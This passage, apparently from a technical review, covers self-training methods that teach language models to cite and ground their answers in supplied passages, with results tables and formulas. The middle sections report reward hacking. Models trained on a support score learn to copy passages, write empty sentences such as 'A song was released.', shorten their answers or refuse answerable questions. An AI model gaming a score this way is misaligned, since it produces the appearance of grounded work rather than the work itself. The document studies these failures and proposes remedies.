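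In one example from the experiments, a model summarised a government report on privacy, and one of its statements drew on three sentences of the report. The model's original citation missed one of the three and included an irrelevant sentence, and it received a reward of 0.547. The best resampled citation fixed both errors but scored only slightly higher, at 0.578.

To avoid sampling every time someone uses the model, Chuang and colleagues turned the selected citations into training pairs. Both answers in a pair make the same statements, but the better one has the selected citations and the worse one has the original citations. They trained on 2,000 documents with questions, using SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model. They tested the result on LongBench-Cite, a set of five tasks with long source texts. GPT-4o graded the citations, so the grader was different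 from the judge that selected them.

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | Average citation F1 | Samples several citations in use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.8 | No |
| Selection among ten sampled citations | 77.5 | Yes |
| Preference optimisation | 77.9 | No |
| Preference optimisation, then selection | 79.1 | Yes |
| Preference optimisation with an NLI checker's scores | 75.0 | No |

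Preference optimisation gained as much as selection at inference, without having to sample and rank several answers. It took about 26 seconds per answer on average, compared with about 183 for sampling and ranking. Training alone gained 4.1 points, and adding sampling at inference raised the gain to 5.3, for the best score of 79.1. Training barely changed the correctness of the answers (69.6 before and 69.8 after).

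The last row is the most useful for comparing judges because the starting model and training procedure were the same, but the scores came from an outside checker. The gain was only 1.2 points, so the model's own probabilities worked better for scoring citations here. A 2026 checker might narrow the gap.

Learning from the model's probabilities also required controlling for citation length. The selected citations were slightly longer on average than the originals, so the model could learn simply to cite more. When the selected citations were longer, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the worse answer's citations until the lengths matched. Training with this step raised citation F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 71.5, while training without it lowered F1 to 60.5.

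SelfCite doesn't fully replace AGREE's checker, because it leaves the statements unchanged. If a sentence is unsupported, SelfCite can only choose the least bad citation for it. Its starting model had also learned to cite from 45,000 examples that commercial models helped produce. When Chuang and colleagues used automatically generated examples instead, citation F1 was 65.7 before preference optimisation and 69.9 after.

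### Preferring, agreeing and verifying

Other methods apply self-judgement to whole answers. *SSFO* (Self-Supervised Faithfulness Optimization; Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer from supplied passages without scoring its answers. The model answers each question once with a passage and once without it, and DPO then trains it to prefer the answer written with the passage.

In *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026), the model answers a mathematics question eight times while it can see the document that the question came from. If at least four final answers agree, the model learns from the reasoning that led to the common answer. If not, the program skips the question. Unlike AGREE, GATES aims to train the model to answer without the document.

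*Self-Verified Distillation* uses no documents. The model works backwards from its solution to guess the question and compares the guess with the real one. It then checks the solution for factual errors and for correctness. It repeats each check five times and rejects the solution if any verdict is negative.

| Method and model | What decides | Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
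| SSFO, Llama-3-8B | Whether the model saw the passage | 900 questions with passages | Questions whose passages contradict what the model remembers | 73.5% | 81.2% |
| GATES, Qwen3-4B-Base | Agreement among eight answers | 551 mathematics questions | 50 similar questions, without the document | 46% | 62% |
| Self-Verified Distillation, Qwen3-4B | The model's own verdicts | 53,125 mathematics questions, before filtering | AIME 2026, a mathematics competition | 59.3% | 69.3% |

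SSFO's gain is the most relevant to grounded answers. Its test, NQ-Swap, uses passages edited to contain a different answer, so a model scores well only if it follows the passage rather than its own memory. On ordinary passages from Natural Questions, the gain was smaller, from 80.2% to 84.4%. The method assumes that an answer written with the passage is better supported than one written without it. This is mostly true, but it doesn't establish that any particular answer is supported. Training still prefers the answer written with the passage when the passage is off topic or the answer adds an unsupported claim.

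During SSFO's training, both answers in a pair became less likely, including the preferred one, which is a warning sign in other settings. Tang and colleagues argue that here the lost probability goes to words from the supplied text. They tested this with instructions to end a proverb in an unusual way, such as "If you want a thing done right, do it right". After training, the requested word became more likely and the familiar one ("yourself") less likely. One of their examples shows a drawback. Asked what cultural imperialism is often called, the original model answered "cultural hegemony", which wasn't in the passage. The trained model repeated the passage's definition almost word for word, which is faithful but doesn't give a name.

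For GATES, Stein and colleagues also trained without the agreement rule, and accuracy on the 50 questions fell from 62% to 54%, a difference of four questions. On four public sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 20.2% before training, 31.1% after training without the rule, and 35.4% with it, so most of the improvement came from learning the reasoning and the rest from choosing it. The comparison probably understates the rule's value, because all 551 questions had already passed a similar filter that required at least five of eight answers to agree. Agreement is also an imperfect check, because all eight answers can share a mistake.

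How the model checked itself made a clear difference in *Self-Verified Distillation*. With the full series of checks, Qwen3-4B gained an average of 8.4 points on two mathematics competitions. (The abstract gives 16.7, which is the sum of the two gains.) When the program only asked the model whether each solution was correct, the gain was 4.9 points. Both versions used eight samples and five verdicts per check. The results show that a model can filter its own reasoning, but they don't show whether it can judge support, because none of the checks compares an answer with a source.

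### Confidence in place of passages

The best-known early method for queries without passages comes from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023). It splits each sampled answer into claims, turns each claim into a question, and has the model answer that question many times. The share of responses that match the most common one serves as the model's confidence in the claim. DPO then trains the model to prefer answers with higher average confidence. The method works only to the extent that the model's responses are more consistent when they are correct than when they are made up.

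Later methods mostly apply the same idea to reasoning, where a program can compare final answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses majority voting as a training signal, and GATES adds a document to it. Other recent work, summarised in *Self-Verified Distillation*, uses the model's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The model's confidence is a poor substitute for a support checker because, like majority voting, it doesn't measure whether the passages support the answer. Training on confidence can make answers more accurate without making them better grounded, and it can't correct a false belief that the model holds firmly.

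### Can a model recognise its own unsupported claims?

All these methods face the objection that they are circular. A model writes an unsupported claim because it can't detect that the claim is unsupported. It then rates the claim as supported, because it judges the claim with the same weights that produced it. Training on the answers it rates as supported makes the mistake more frequent.

The argument's first step is only partly true, because a sampled answer may by chance contain an error that most other samples from the same model avoid. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* counts the gap between generating and verifying as positive if the answer selected from n samples is right more often than a single sample. Plain majority voting was enough to produce such a gap on three of the paper's test sets, so choosing the model's most common answer can avoid some errors.

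Writing and judging draw on the same knowledge, but judging needs less of it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. All of the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones declined faster than their ability to recognise them. The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 for real share prices and basketball scores.

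Davidson and colleagues found an important exception. After they changed a fact in the training data, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Filtering answers with such a model would keep outdated ones. However, these experiments test memory, whereas a judge of support is given the passage. Comparing one sentence with one passage should be easier than writing an answer from five passages.

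General-purpose models are good at this comparison. Qwen3-32B scores 77.6% on LLM-AggreFact, close to the best dedicated checkers. An unnamed frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson tested on a sample of the claims caught 79.5% of the unsupported ones, compared with about two-thirds for the two commercial checkers. But on an October 2026 leaderboard that Hobbs and Hinson cite, the latest models from four leading developers, including Google and OpenAI, had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied document. So models can recognise most errors of a kind they also make, at least when another system made them.

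Models may be worse at detecting their own errors than errors in other text. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correct a mistake in a user's text but miss the identical mistake in their own output, and models that favour their own answers when they revise. It also cites doubts that models are reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at writing a good one. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to produce better solutions didn't make it better at checking them, but training it to check its solutions improved both its checking and its solutions.

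A model's size may also affect how well it judges its own answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones when it revised them, while models with 12 billion or more made better use of their own feedback. A 4-billion-parameter model could improve by itself on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but not on those with six to eight. However, *Self-Verified Distillation* reports an average gain of 3.2 points in mathematics even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The two results are compatible if choosing among finished solutions is easier than revising them.

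An imperfect judge doesn't necessarily make errors grow, either. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are good, and it approves 70% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. Although the model judges poorly, 48% of the answers it approves are good, so the training data still improves. The data fails to improve only if the model approves bad answers at least as readily as good ones.

It also helps to give the judge information that the writer didn't have, which merely rereading the answer doesn't provide. GATES gives the judge a document, and SelfCite compares the model's behaviour with and without the cited text instead of asking the model for a judgement.

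Errors that the model makes every time are the hardest to remove. If all four answers to the grammar question say that complex sentences are typical of legal prose, and the model judges that claim to be supported, selection can't remove it and training will reinforce it. An outside checker has to choose from the same four answers, but it was trained on different data, so it's more likely to detect that neither passage mentions legal prose. AGREE would then at least list the sentence as unsupported.

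## How the score can rise without better grounding: copying, short answers and refusals

Even if the checker made no mistakes, a model could raise its grounding score in AGREE without getting better at supporting sentences of its own. The score is an average over an answer's sentences, so the model can raise it by changing which kinds of sentence it writes. *Copying Is Not Grounding* measures how models from 2024 to 2026 do this when training rewards them for the share of supported sentences.

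### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

The study separates copied from authored sentences by matching strings. A word in the answer counts as copied if it lies in a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words do, and as authored otherwise. For example, a 12-word sentence that repeats seven consecutive words from a passage counts as copied. If it repeats only four, it counts as authored, and so does a close paraphrase.

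A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it as supported when given the question instead of the passages. One example from the study is "The song was released", in answer to a question about a song. For the grammar question, "Some sentences contain an independent clause and a dependent clause" would probably be vacuous, because the question already presupposes it. Such a sentence can count as fully supported even though it gives the reader no new information.

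### Why copying raises the score

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the passages support and s_a the same share for the authored ones. The score R is the number of supported sentences divided by n:

R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n

If ρ stands for the copied share, n_c/n, this becomes

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

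The score is the support rate of the authored sentences, s_a, plus the fraction of sentences copied times the difference between the copied sentences' support rate, s_c, and s_a. With s_a = 0.80, s_c = 0.96 and 40% of the sentences copied, the score is 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.864. Copying 70% raises the score to 0.912, although the authored sentences are no more reliable. To reach 0.912 while still copying 40%, the model would have to raise s_a to 0.88, which means removing two-fifths of the errors in its authored sentences. The same algebra holds for AGREE's grounding score, with average checker scores in place of the two support rates.

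The bonus exists only if copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones. To test this, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from four untrained models on four datasets. Averaged over the models, authored sentences were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, 15.3% of authored sentences were unsupported, compared with 4.2% of copied ones.

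A checker that overrates shared words could produce this gap by itself, but human annotators found it too. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers, annotators marked unsupported parts in 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves and 1.9% of the copied ones. So high scores for copied sentences are mostly correct. But these sentences are supported because they repeat the passage, so they reveal little about how well the model supports what it writes itself.

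### What models do when trained on the score

Ye and colleagues suggested treating grounding as a preference in future work and training for it with reinforcement learning. *Copying Is Not Grounding* tests roughly this idea, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A refusal is an answer in which every sentence declines to answer. The vacuous share covers only supported authored sentences.

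| Training | Score | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
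| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO raised the score almost to its maximum but made the answers much worse. They shrank within the first quarter of training, and by the end 81% of them contained no authored sentence. Llama-3.1-8B learned an even simpler way to raise the score. After training, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which scored 99.8 with a correctness of 0.5.

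DPO shifted the model less. The model learned from pairs of the original model's answers, ranked by the score, and copying rose by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers used only pairs whose two answers copied almost equally and had nearly the same number of sentences, copying still rose by 6 points. Training a model to prefer better-supported answers can therefore push it towards the wording of the passages even when the answers in each pair barely differ in copying.

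The usual defence is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its original behaviour. It kept copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. A stronger penalty wouldn't solve this. In theory, the best a model can do under such a penalty is to give each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model and β the strength of the penalty. Take two answers that were equally likely at first and score 0.864 and 0.912. With β = 0.04, the value in these experiments, the second becomes 3.3 times as likely as the first. With β = 0.4 it becomes only 1.13 times as likely, but an answer whose higher score came from better writing would get the same reduced boost. The penalty weakens all improvement equally.

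Penalizing copying directly worked worse. The penalty equaled the measured difference in support between copied text and text the model wrote itself, so that copying would no longer raise the score. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. Across all the tests, 47% of the refusals by models trained this way were for questions that the passages answered at least in part. The vacuous share rose almost in step with refusals, probably because the checker often accepts a sentence such as "The passages do not contain the answer" even when it is given no passages.

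GRPO makes these problems worse because it reinforces or discourages each answer as a whole. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two good authored sentences and one unsupported one. The answers score 1 and 2/3, so GRPO reinforces the copied sentence in the first and discourages the two good ones in the second. The second answer would also have scored 1 if the model had left out the unsupported sentence, so the model can raise its score by writing less. Among the sentences in the sampled answers that GRPO would have reinforced or discouraged, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported, non-vacuous authored ones, so it would barely have distinguished between the two kinds.

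### Crediting only what the model writes

The remedy in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives each sentence its own reward. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copying:** less than half of it is copied.
- **Vacuity:** the checker gives it a support score below 0.5 when it sees only the question.
- **Support:** the checker gives it a score p above 0.5 when it sees the passages.

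A sentence that fails any test gets 0 credit. Otherwise, its credit is 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.58 at p = 0.75, about 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1.

ASC then compares each sentence with all the others in the eight answers sampled for the question, just as GRPO compares whole answers. A failed sentence always ranks at the bottom of its group, whichever answer it came from. In one example, an answer has a copied sentence, a vacuous one and a well-supported authored one. GRPO gives all three a weight of +0.5, while ASC gives the authored sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0. ASC needs questions, passages and a checker but no reference answers, so it requires no more supervision than AGREE.

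The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. Gemma-4-31B judged the errors, and a checker not used in training counted the supported sentences. The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. All the trained versions in it used a KL penalty. "Support per sentence" means rewarding each sentence separately, without the copying and vacuity tests.

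| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 4.9% |
| GRPO | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 79.7% |
| Support per sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty gives by far the lowest error rate, because the model declines four questions in five and so has few chances to make errors. The error rate therefore has to be read alongside the number of supported sentences. Over all 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC lowered the authored error rate by 38% at the median and raised the number of supported authored sentences by 46%. The other methods lowered errors by 31% to 36%, usually with more copying, more refusals or shorter answers. ASC's correctness on ASQA stayed within a point of the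 original models', and two judging models rated its answers about as good as theirs.

Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors but found it smaller than Gemma's verdicts had indicated. They checked authored sentences from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 ELI5 questions and found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after. That is a reduction of about 25%, compared with 38% under Gemma's verdicts for the same model and dataset.

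Each test prevents the shortcut it targets. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words, more than before training. Without the vacuity test, its error rate on ExpertQA, one of the unfamiliar datasets, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. A model could in theory evade the copying test by changing a few words, but ASC produced fewer near-copies than the original model in 17 of the 20 combinations.

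ASC does poorly on questions the passages don't answer. A refusal earns no credit, so the trained models almost stop refusing, even though 85% of the original models' refusals came when the passages lacked the answer. ASC's models answer most of those questions anyway, and in Gemma's comparisons of these answers with the refusals, the refusals won more often (ASC's win rate was 32%, counting ties as half). For a company whose documents often lack the answer, this could outweigh ASC's gains. The researchers suggest combining ASC with training that rewards justified refusals.

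### Does best-of-n fine-tuning have the same effect?

AGREE uses neither GRPO nor DPO, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* doesn't fine-tune any model on its best-scoring answers. There is evidence for three of the four steps in the argument that AGREE also teaches copying.

1. Copied sentences score higher than authored ones. The researchers measured this for every model and dataset.
2. Answers to the same question differ in how much they copy, and those that copy more score higher. They measured this too.
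3. The selector therefore tends to pick answers that copy more. When the researchers took the highest-scoring of eight samples, copying rose for every model and dataset.
4. A model fine-tuned on the selected answers copies more. This is an inference.

The direction of the inference seems sound, since fine-tuning teaches the model whatever traits the selected answers share. The DPO results also support it, because the model learned from its own earlier answers, ranked by the same kind of score. But DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answers, so it may exaggerate the shift.

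The size of the effect depends on how closely score and copying go together. If both vary roughly normally among the samples for a query, the best of four copies more than the average sample by about

1.03 × r × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the copied share and r its correlation with the score. With invented but plausible values of σ = 0.15 and r = 0.3, the selected answers copy about 5 percentage points more than average. With r = 0.6 the difference is about 9 points. Either is far less than the 34 points that GRPO added, so one round of AGREE probably causes a mild shift.

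Selection also limits how common refusals can become. If a model refuses 6% of the time, the best of four samples can be a refusal at most 22% of the time, and only if refusals always score highest.

Two features of AGREE may make copying more likely. Its prompt allows the model to reuse the passages' wording, whereas the prompt in *Copying Is Not Grounding* tells the model to answer in its own words. Even with that instruction, Qwen3.5-9B copied 39% of its answers on ASQA. AGREE also ranks answers by decimal scores. When all four answers are fully supported, a yes-or-no score leaves a tie, but AGREE picks the answer with the highest checker scores, which may well be the closest to the source. In the base-model samples, the training checker accepted 91% of the authored sentences that most resembled a passage sentence and 75% of those that least resembled one.

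### Pasted passages and thin answers

The usual evaluation could easily miss a shift toward copying. *Learning to generate answers with citations via factual consistency models* tests this by using the retrieved passages as the answer and comparing the result with CaLF's answers on ASQA.

| Answer | Citation recall | Correctness | Fluency | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaLF | 84.1 | 39.9 | 80.1 | 71 |
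| All retrieved passages | 98.2 | 50.6 | 11.8 | 628 |
| First passage only | 97.9 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 211 |
| First 100 tokens | 96.1 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 100 |

The pasted passages beat the trained model on citation recall and correctness, the two main measures in AGREE's evaluation, but they resemble human answers much less. They score 25.3 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that an answer shares in order with the reference answer, while CaLF scores 40.5. Their fluency is also far lower, as measured by MAUVE, which compares a set of answers with human-written ones. MAUVE is sensitive to length, but length can't fully explain the low score, because the 100-token version is close in length to the average reference answer (113 tokens) and still scores only 16.2.

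CaLF's training also showed signs of thin answers. Its developers cut the training weight of the token that ends an answer to 0.02 because the models otherwise tended to stop after one sentence. On ELI5, human raters gave CaLF's answers 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.13 for the model fine-tuned on four examples, although CaLF's citations were much better. The developers attribute the lower score to poor retrieval: when the passages were unhelpful, CaLF stayed close to them and wrote accurate but unhelpful answers. On ASQA, where retrieval worked better, CaLF's answers were more informative than the other model's. These figures are rough, since they rest on only 30 answers per model and dataset. Still, CaLF scored lower on ELI5 even though its filter also required answers to include expected facts, which AGREE's selection does not require.

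### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, argue that models should copy more, because every paraphrase can introduce an error and a copied sentence is its own evidence. In medicine, for instance, a patient may be unable to tell whether a reworded statement still matches its source. The researchers compared the answers of six models in RAGTruth and found that models that copied more hallucinated less.

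Their method generates six answers to each question, three ordinary ones and three that copy heavily. One copying method only orders extracted sentences, another adds short linking sentences, and the third has the model revise its answer until it copies enough. Filters remove answers that are unsupported, off topic or hard to read. A judging model then ranks the rest, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best copying answer.

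After training with the new method on 365 questions, Llama-3-8B scored 92.8% on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test whose passages contradict well-known facts. The best competing method scored 80.2% after training on 18,000 examples. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though the test used only the remaining FaithEval questions. On ConFiQA, a similar dataset it hadn't trained on, the new method still beat the others that hadn't trained on it by about 5 to 9 points. It also improved accuracy on unaltered passages, so the model hadn't merely learned to accept false statements.

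Long and colleagues distinguish this from blind copying. They measure how much of an answer consists of copied fragments, and also a density that gives more weight to long ones:

density = (sum of the squared fragment lengths) / (length of the answer)

A 20-word answer containing two copied eight-word fragments has a density of 6.4, while one containing 16 separate copied words has a density of 0.8. CoCoLex, a competing method, had a density of about 50 because it copied very long passages verbatim, but its responses contained the correct answer to only 17.9% of FaithEval's questions. The model trained by Long and colleagues had a density of about 10, and its responses contained the correct answer to 37.2%. Copying evidently helps when the model picks the relevant text.

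The results don't transfer directly to training on queries alone, because a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the training answers. Where reference answers were available, the program also added the correct one to the preferred response and wrong ones to the rejected copying responses. Without this step, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Copying still helped, since training without the copying answers gave consistently worse results. The gains were also smaller when the evidence was unclear. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, Llama-3-8B improved from 75.5% to 86.9%, but where they had first disagreed, it improved only from 48.9% to 51.3%.

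The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that copied text is better supported, but they test different abilities. Long and colleagues mostly test whether a model picks the answer given in the passage, which copying helps with. *Copying Is Not Grounding* tests whether a model can explain something in its own words without adding errors, which can't be measured from copied text. The paper accepts that ordinary support scores are adequate when users want verbatim quotes.

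A developer who wants written explanations could add the copying and vacuity tests to AGREE with little extra computation, because the copying test only matches strings and the vacuity test takes one more checker call per authored sentence. Using the tests to choose whole answers would still reinforce any copied sentence in the chosen answer. Setting CaLF's token weights to zero in copied and vacuous sentences would avoid this by keeping the model from learning to write them.

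## Repeating the loop and learning from rejected answers

AGREE trains the model once, on answers the model wrote before training. The trained model could answer the queries again, and training could continue on the best of the new answers. This would mainly help with queries for which every sampled answer is poor, since a single round can't improve those. If the first round makes well-grounded answers more common, the model will write one for some of those queries in the second. In theory the effect is large, since three perfect rounds of best-of-four selection are equivalent to choosing the best of 64 samples.

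A second round also lets the checker score citations that the model placed itself, which never happens during AGREE's training. The checker can then reject answers with misplaced citations. But the new samples repeat any habits the model learned by mistake in the first round, such as copying or brevity. They also resemble each other more, so each round has less to choose from.

### START: three rounds on invented documents

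Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, built a repeated version of the procedure, named START, and tested it on Llama-2-13B. They used the raw model, which Meta hadn't trained to follow instructions, and it produced very few answers worth learning from. START therefore begins with a warm-up, for which the model makes its own training data from 5,000 bare questions:

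1. The model answers a question from memory, in at most five statements.
2. It splits the answer into separate claims, which a program groups at random.
3. It writes a document of about 100 words for each group of claims.
4. The program adds unrelated documents, written for other questions, and gives each statement a citation to the document made from its claims.

The answer comes before the sources, so the sources support it whether or not it is correct. The TRUE checker accepted 92.3% of the statements. The model then trained on only a fifth of these examples, because Huang and colleagues wanted its later answers to stay varied.

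Each round after the warm-up has two stages. In the first, the model samples several answers to each question from the invented documents, and the program ranks them by

reward = 1{the cited documents support every statement} × coverage / robustness

Coverage is the share of claims in the model's original answer that the new answer also contains. It lets START reward completeness without a human reference answer, which AGREE doesn't attempt. Robustness is the probability of the answer given only the relevant documents, divided by its probability given all of them. A value near 1 means that the unrelated documents made little difference. As printed, however, the reward formula divides by robustness, which oddly favors answers that draw on unrelated documents. Such an answer is less probable without those documents, so its robustness falls below 1 and its reward rises. START fine-tunes the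 model on the top-ranked answer to each question.

The second stage uses answers that AGREE would throw away. DPO trains the model to prefer the top-ranked answer over well-supported answers that leave out much of the content, and over fuller answers with poor support.

In the first round, 42.5% of the samples passed with the warm-up and only 3.24% without it. Huang and colleagues don't define this pass rate, but it is presumably the share of samples that meet the two thresholds in their appendix: support for every statement and a coverage of at least 0.8. Both figures come from the invented documents, so part of the increase may only reflect practice with documents of that kind. By the third round, the rates were 95.9% with the warm-up and 83.8% without it.

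The results on real test questions, with retrieved passages, were as follows.

| After | ASQA: citation F1 | ASQA: correctness | ELI5: citation F1 | ELI5: correctness | StrategyQA: citation F1 | StrategyQA: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 23.5 | 39.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 61.2 |
| Round 1 | 72.0 | 42.2 | 48.9 | 11.3 | 46.4 | 73.4 |
| Round 2 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 65.3 | 10.0 | 53.0 | 72.7 |
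| Round 3 | 80.0 | 44.2 | 65.6 | 9.6 | 58.2 | 69.6 |

The warm-up made the first round of learning from sampled answers productive, but it didn't improve citations by itself. After the warm-up alone, the model's citation F1 on ASQA was 23.5, well below the 38.9 it reached with few-shot prompting. Even ten passes over the invented data did less for citations than one round of learning from sampled answers.

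Most of the gain came in round 1, and by round 3 citation quality had nearly stopped improving on ASQA and ELI5. Citation recall on ASQA ended at 76.2, compared with 64.0 for AGREE's Llama with four rounds of search. The TRUE checker both selected START's training answers and graded the results, so these scores are probably too high. Human raters found START's statements fully supported more often than ChatGPT's (76% against 69%), but they read only 30 answers from each system.

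From the first round to the third, correctness rose by 2 points on ASQA but fell by 1.7 points on ELI5 and 3.8 points on StrategyQA.

### What the rejected answers contribute

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the warm-up, and again with fine-tuning on selected answers alone. The second version is close to running AGREE three times.

| Test set and version | Citation F1, rounds 1 to 3 | Correctness, rounds 1 to 3 |
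|---|---|---|
| ASQA, full START | 72.0 to 80.0 | 42.2 to 44.2 |
| ASQA, no warm-up | 34.4 to 62.4 | 35.7 to 28.6 |
| ASQA, selected answers alone | 44.6 to 57.0 | 40.6 to 40.7 |
| ELI5, full START | 48.9 to 65.6 | 11.3 to 9.6 |
| ELI5, no warm-up | 14.4 to 42.2 | 12.1 to 6.4 |
| ELI5, selected answers alone | 16.9 to 25.7 | 12.9 to 11.9 |
| StrategyQA, full START | 46.4 to 58.2 | 73.4 to 69.6 |
| StrategyQA, no warm-up | 17.6 to 41.9 | 65.9 to 70.4 |
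| StrategyQA, selected answers alone | 22.9 to 32.4 | 63.7 to 67.8 |

Learning from rejected answers greatly improved citations. After three rounds on ASQA, training on selected answers alone gave a citation F1 of 57.0, lower than full START reached after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model mostly learns the form of citations from good answers, and learns what makes a citation good by comparing those answers with worse ones. The results fit this explanation, though the DPO stage also gives the model an extra pass of training in every round.

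Training that pushes harder for support may reduce correctness. On ELI5, training on selected answers alone raised citation F1 by 8.8 points and lowered correctness by 1.0. Full START raised citation F1 by 16.7 points and lowered correctness by 1.7, while the version without the warm-up raised citation F1 by 27.8 points and lowered correctness by 5.7. On ASQA, the version without the warm-up also gained the most in citations and lost the most in correctness.

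StrategyQA doesn't fit, because the version without the warm-up gained 24 points in citation F1 there and its correctness also rose by 4.5. Full START's drop of 3.8 points on that set is about 19 questions out of 490, so some of it could be chance. Besides pressure, the versions also differ in the models they started the first round from. The one without a warm-up had few passing answers to learn from at first, which may have made its training data narrow as well as small. The results don't include answer length, which would help separate these explanations because a shorter ELI5 answer has less room for the expected claims.

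After three rounds, full START was still correct more often on ASQA (44.2 against 40.7) and StrategyQA (69.6 against 67.8) than the version trained only on selected answers. The selected-answers version did better only on ELI5.

### Why the answers become more alike

Researchers use the term model collapse for what can happen when a model trains repeatedly on its own output: rare content disappears, the answers become more uniform, and eventually quality falls. This isn't inevitable, even without a checker. Suppose the model learns from unfiltered samples drawn exactly according to its own probabilities p(y). The average push on its weights is

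Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual samples move the model about at random, but there is no steady drift.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested what causes the drift in practice. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on all of its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The entropy of its answers, a measure of how much they vary, fell by 60% over four rounds. Accuracy on a separate test hardly changed overall (57.3% before and 56.7% after), but it fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident.

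Two ordinary settings caused the drift. The model trained on each answer twice, which pulled it towards that answer, and nucleus sampling at 0.95 removed the less likely words. When Sumit and colleagues used a single pass and exact sampling, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that combination only once. Nucleus sampling also reinforces itself. Whenever the top word has a probability of at least 0.95, it is the only word that can be sampled, and the share of words for which this happened rose from 73% at the start to 90% at the end.

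AGREE's Llama used the same nucleus setting and four passes over each answer. Repeating that recipe would probably make the answers less varied, even if the program picked them at random.

Selection narrows them further. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which the model produces K samples, a chooser favours those with a higher reward r, and the model learns to imitate the choices perfectly. They proved that each round raises the average of eʳ by at least

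(K − 1)/K × (variance of eʳ) / (maximum of eʳ)

The guaranteed gain is therefore proportional to how much the answers still differ in reward. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches the maximum and its variance goes to zero, so improvement stops. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to choosers with different preferences and finds the same limit when their preferences are identical.

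Ferbach and colleagues show that repeated selection leaves the model with all the answers that share the highest reward, in their original proportions. The choice between yes-or-no and decimal scores therefore matters for grounded answers, because it affects which answers tie. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers copy the passages, 30% are well supported in the model's own words, and 40% have poor support. With a yes-or-no score, the first two groups tie. One perfect round of best-of-four selection makes each about 49% of the output, and further rounds leave them equal. If a decimal score gives the copied answers 0.97 and the others at most 0.93, copied answers make up 76% of the output after one round and over 99% after two. Repeating AGREE could therefore leave the model with only one style of answer because the checker scores that style slightly higher.

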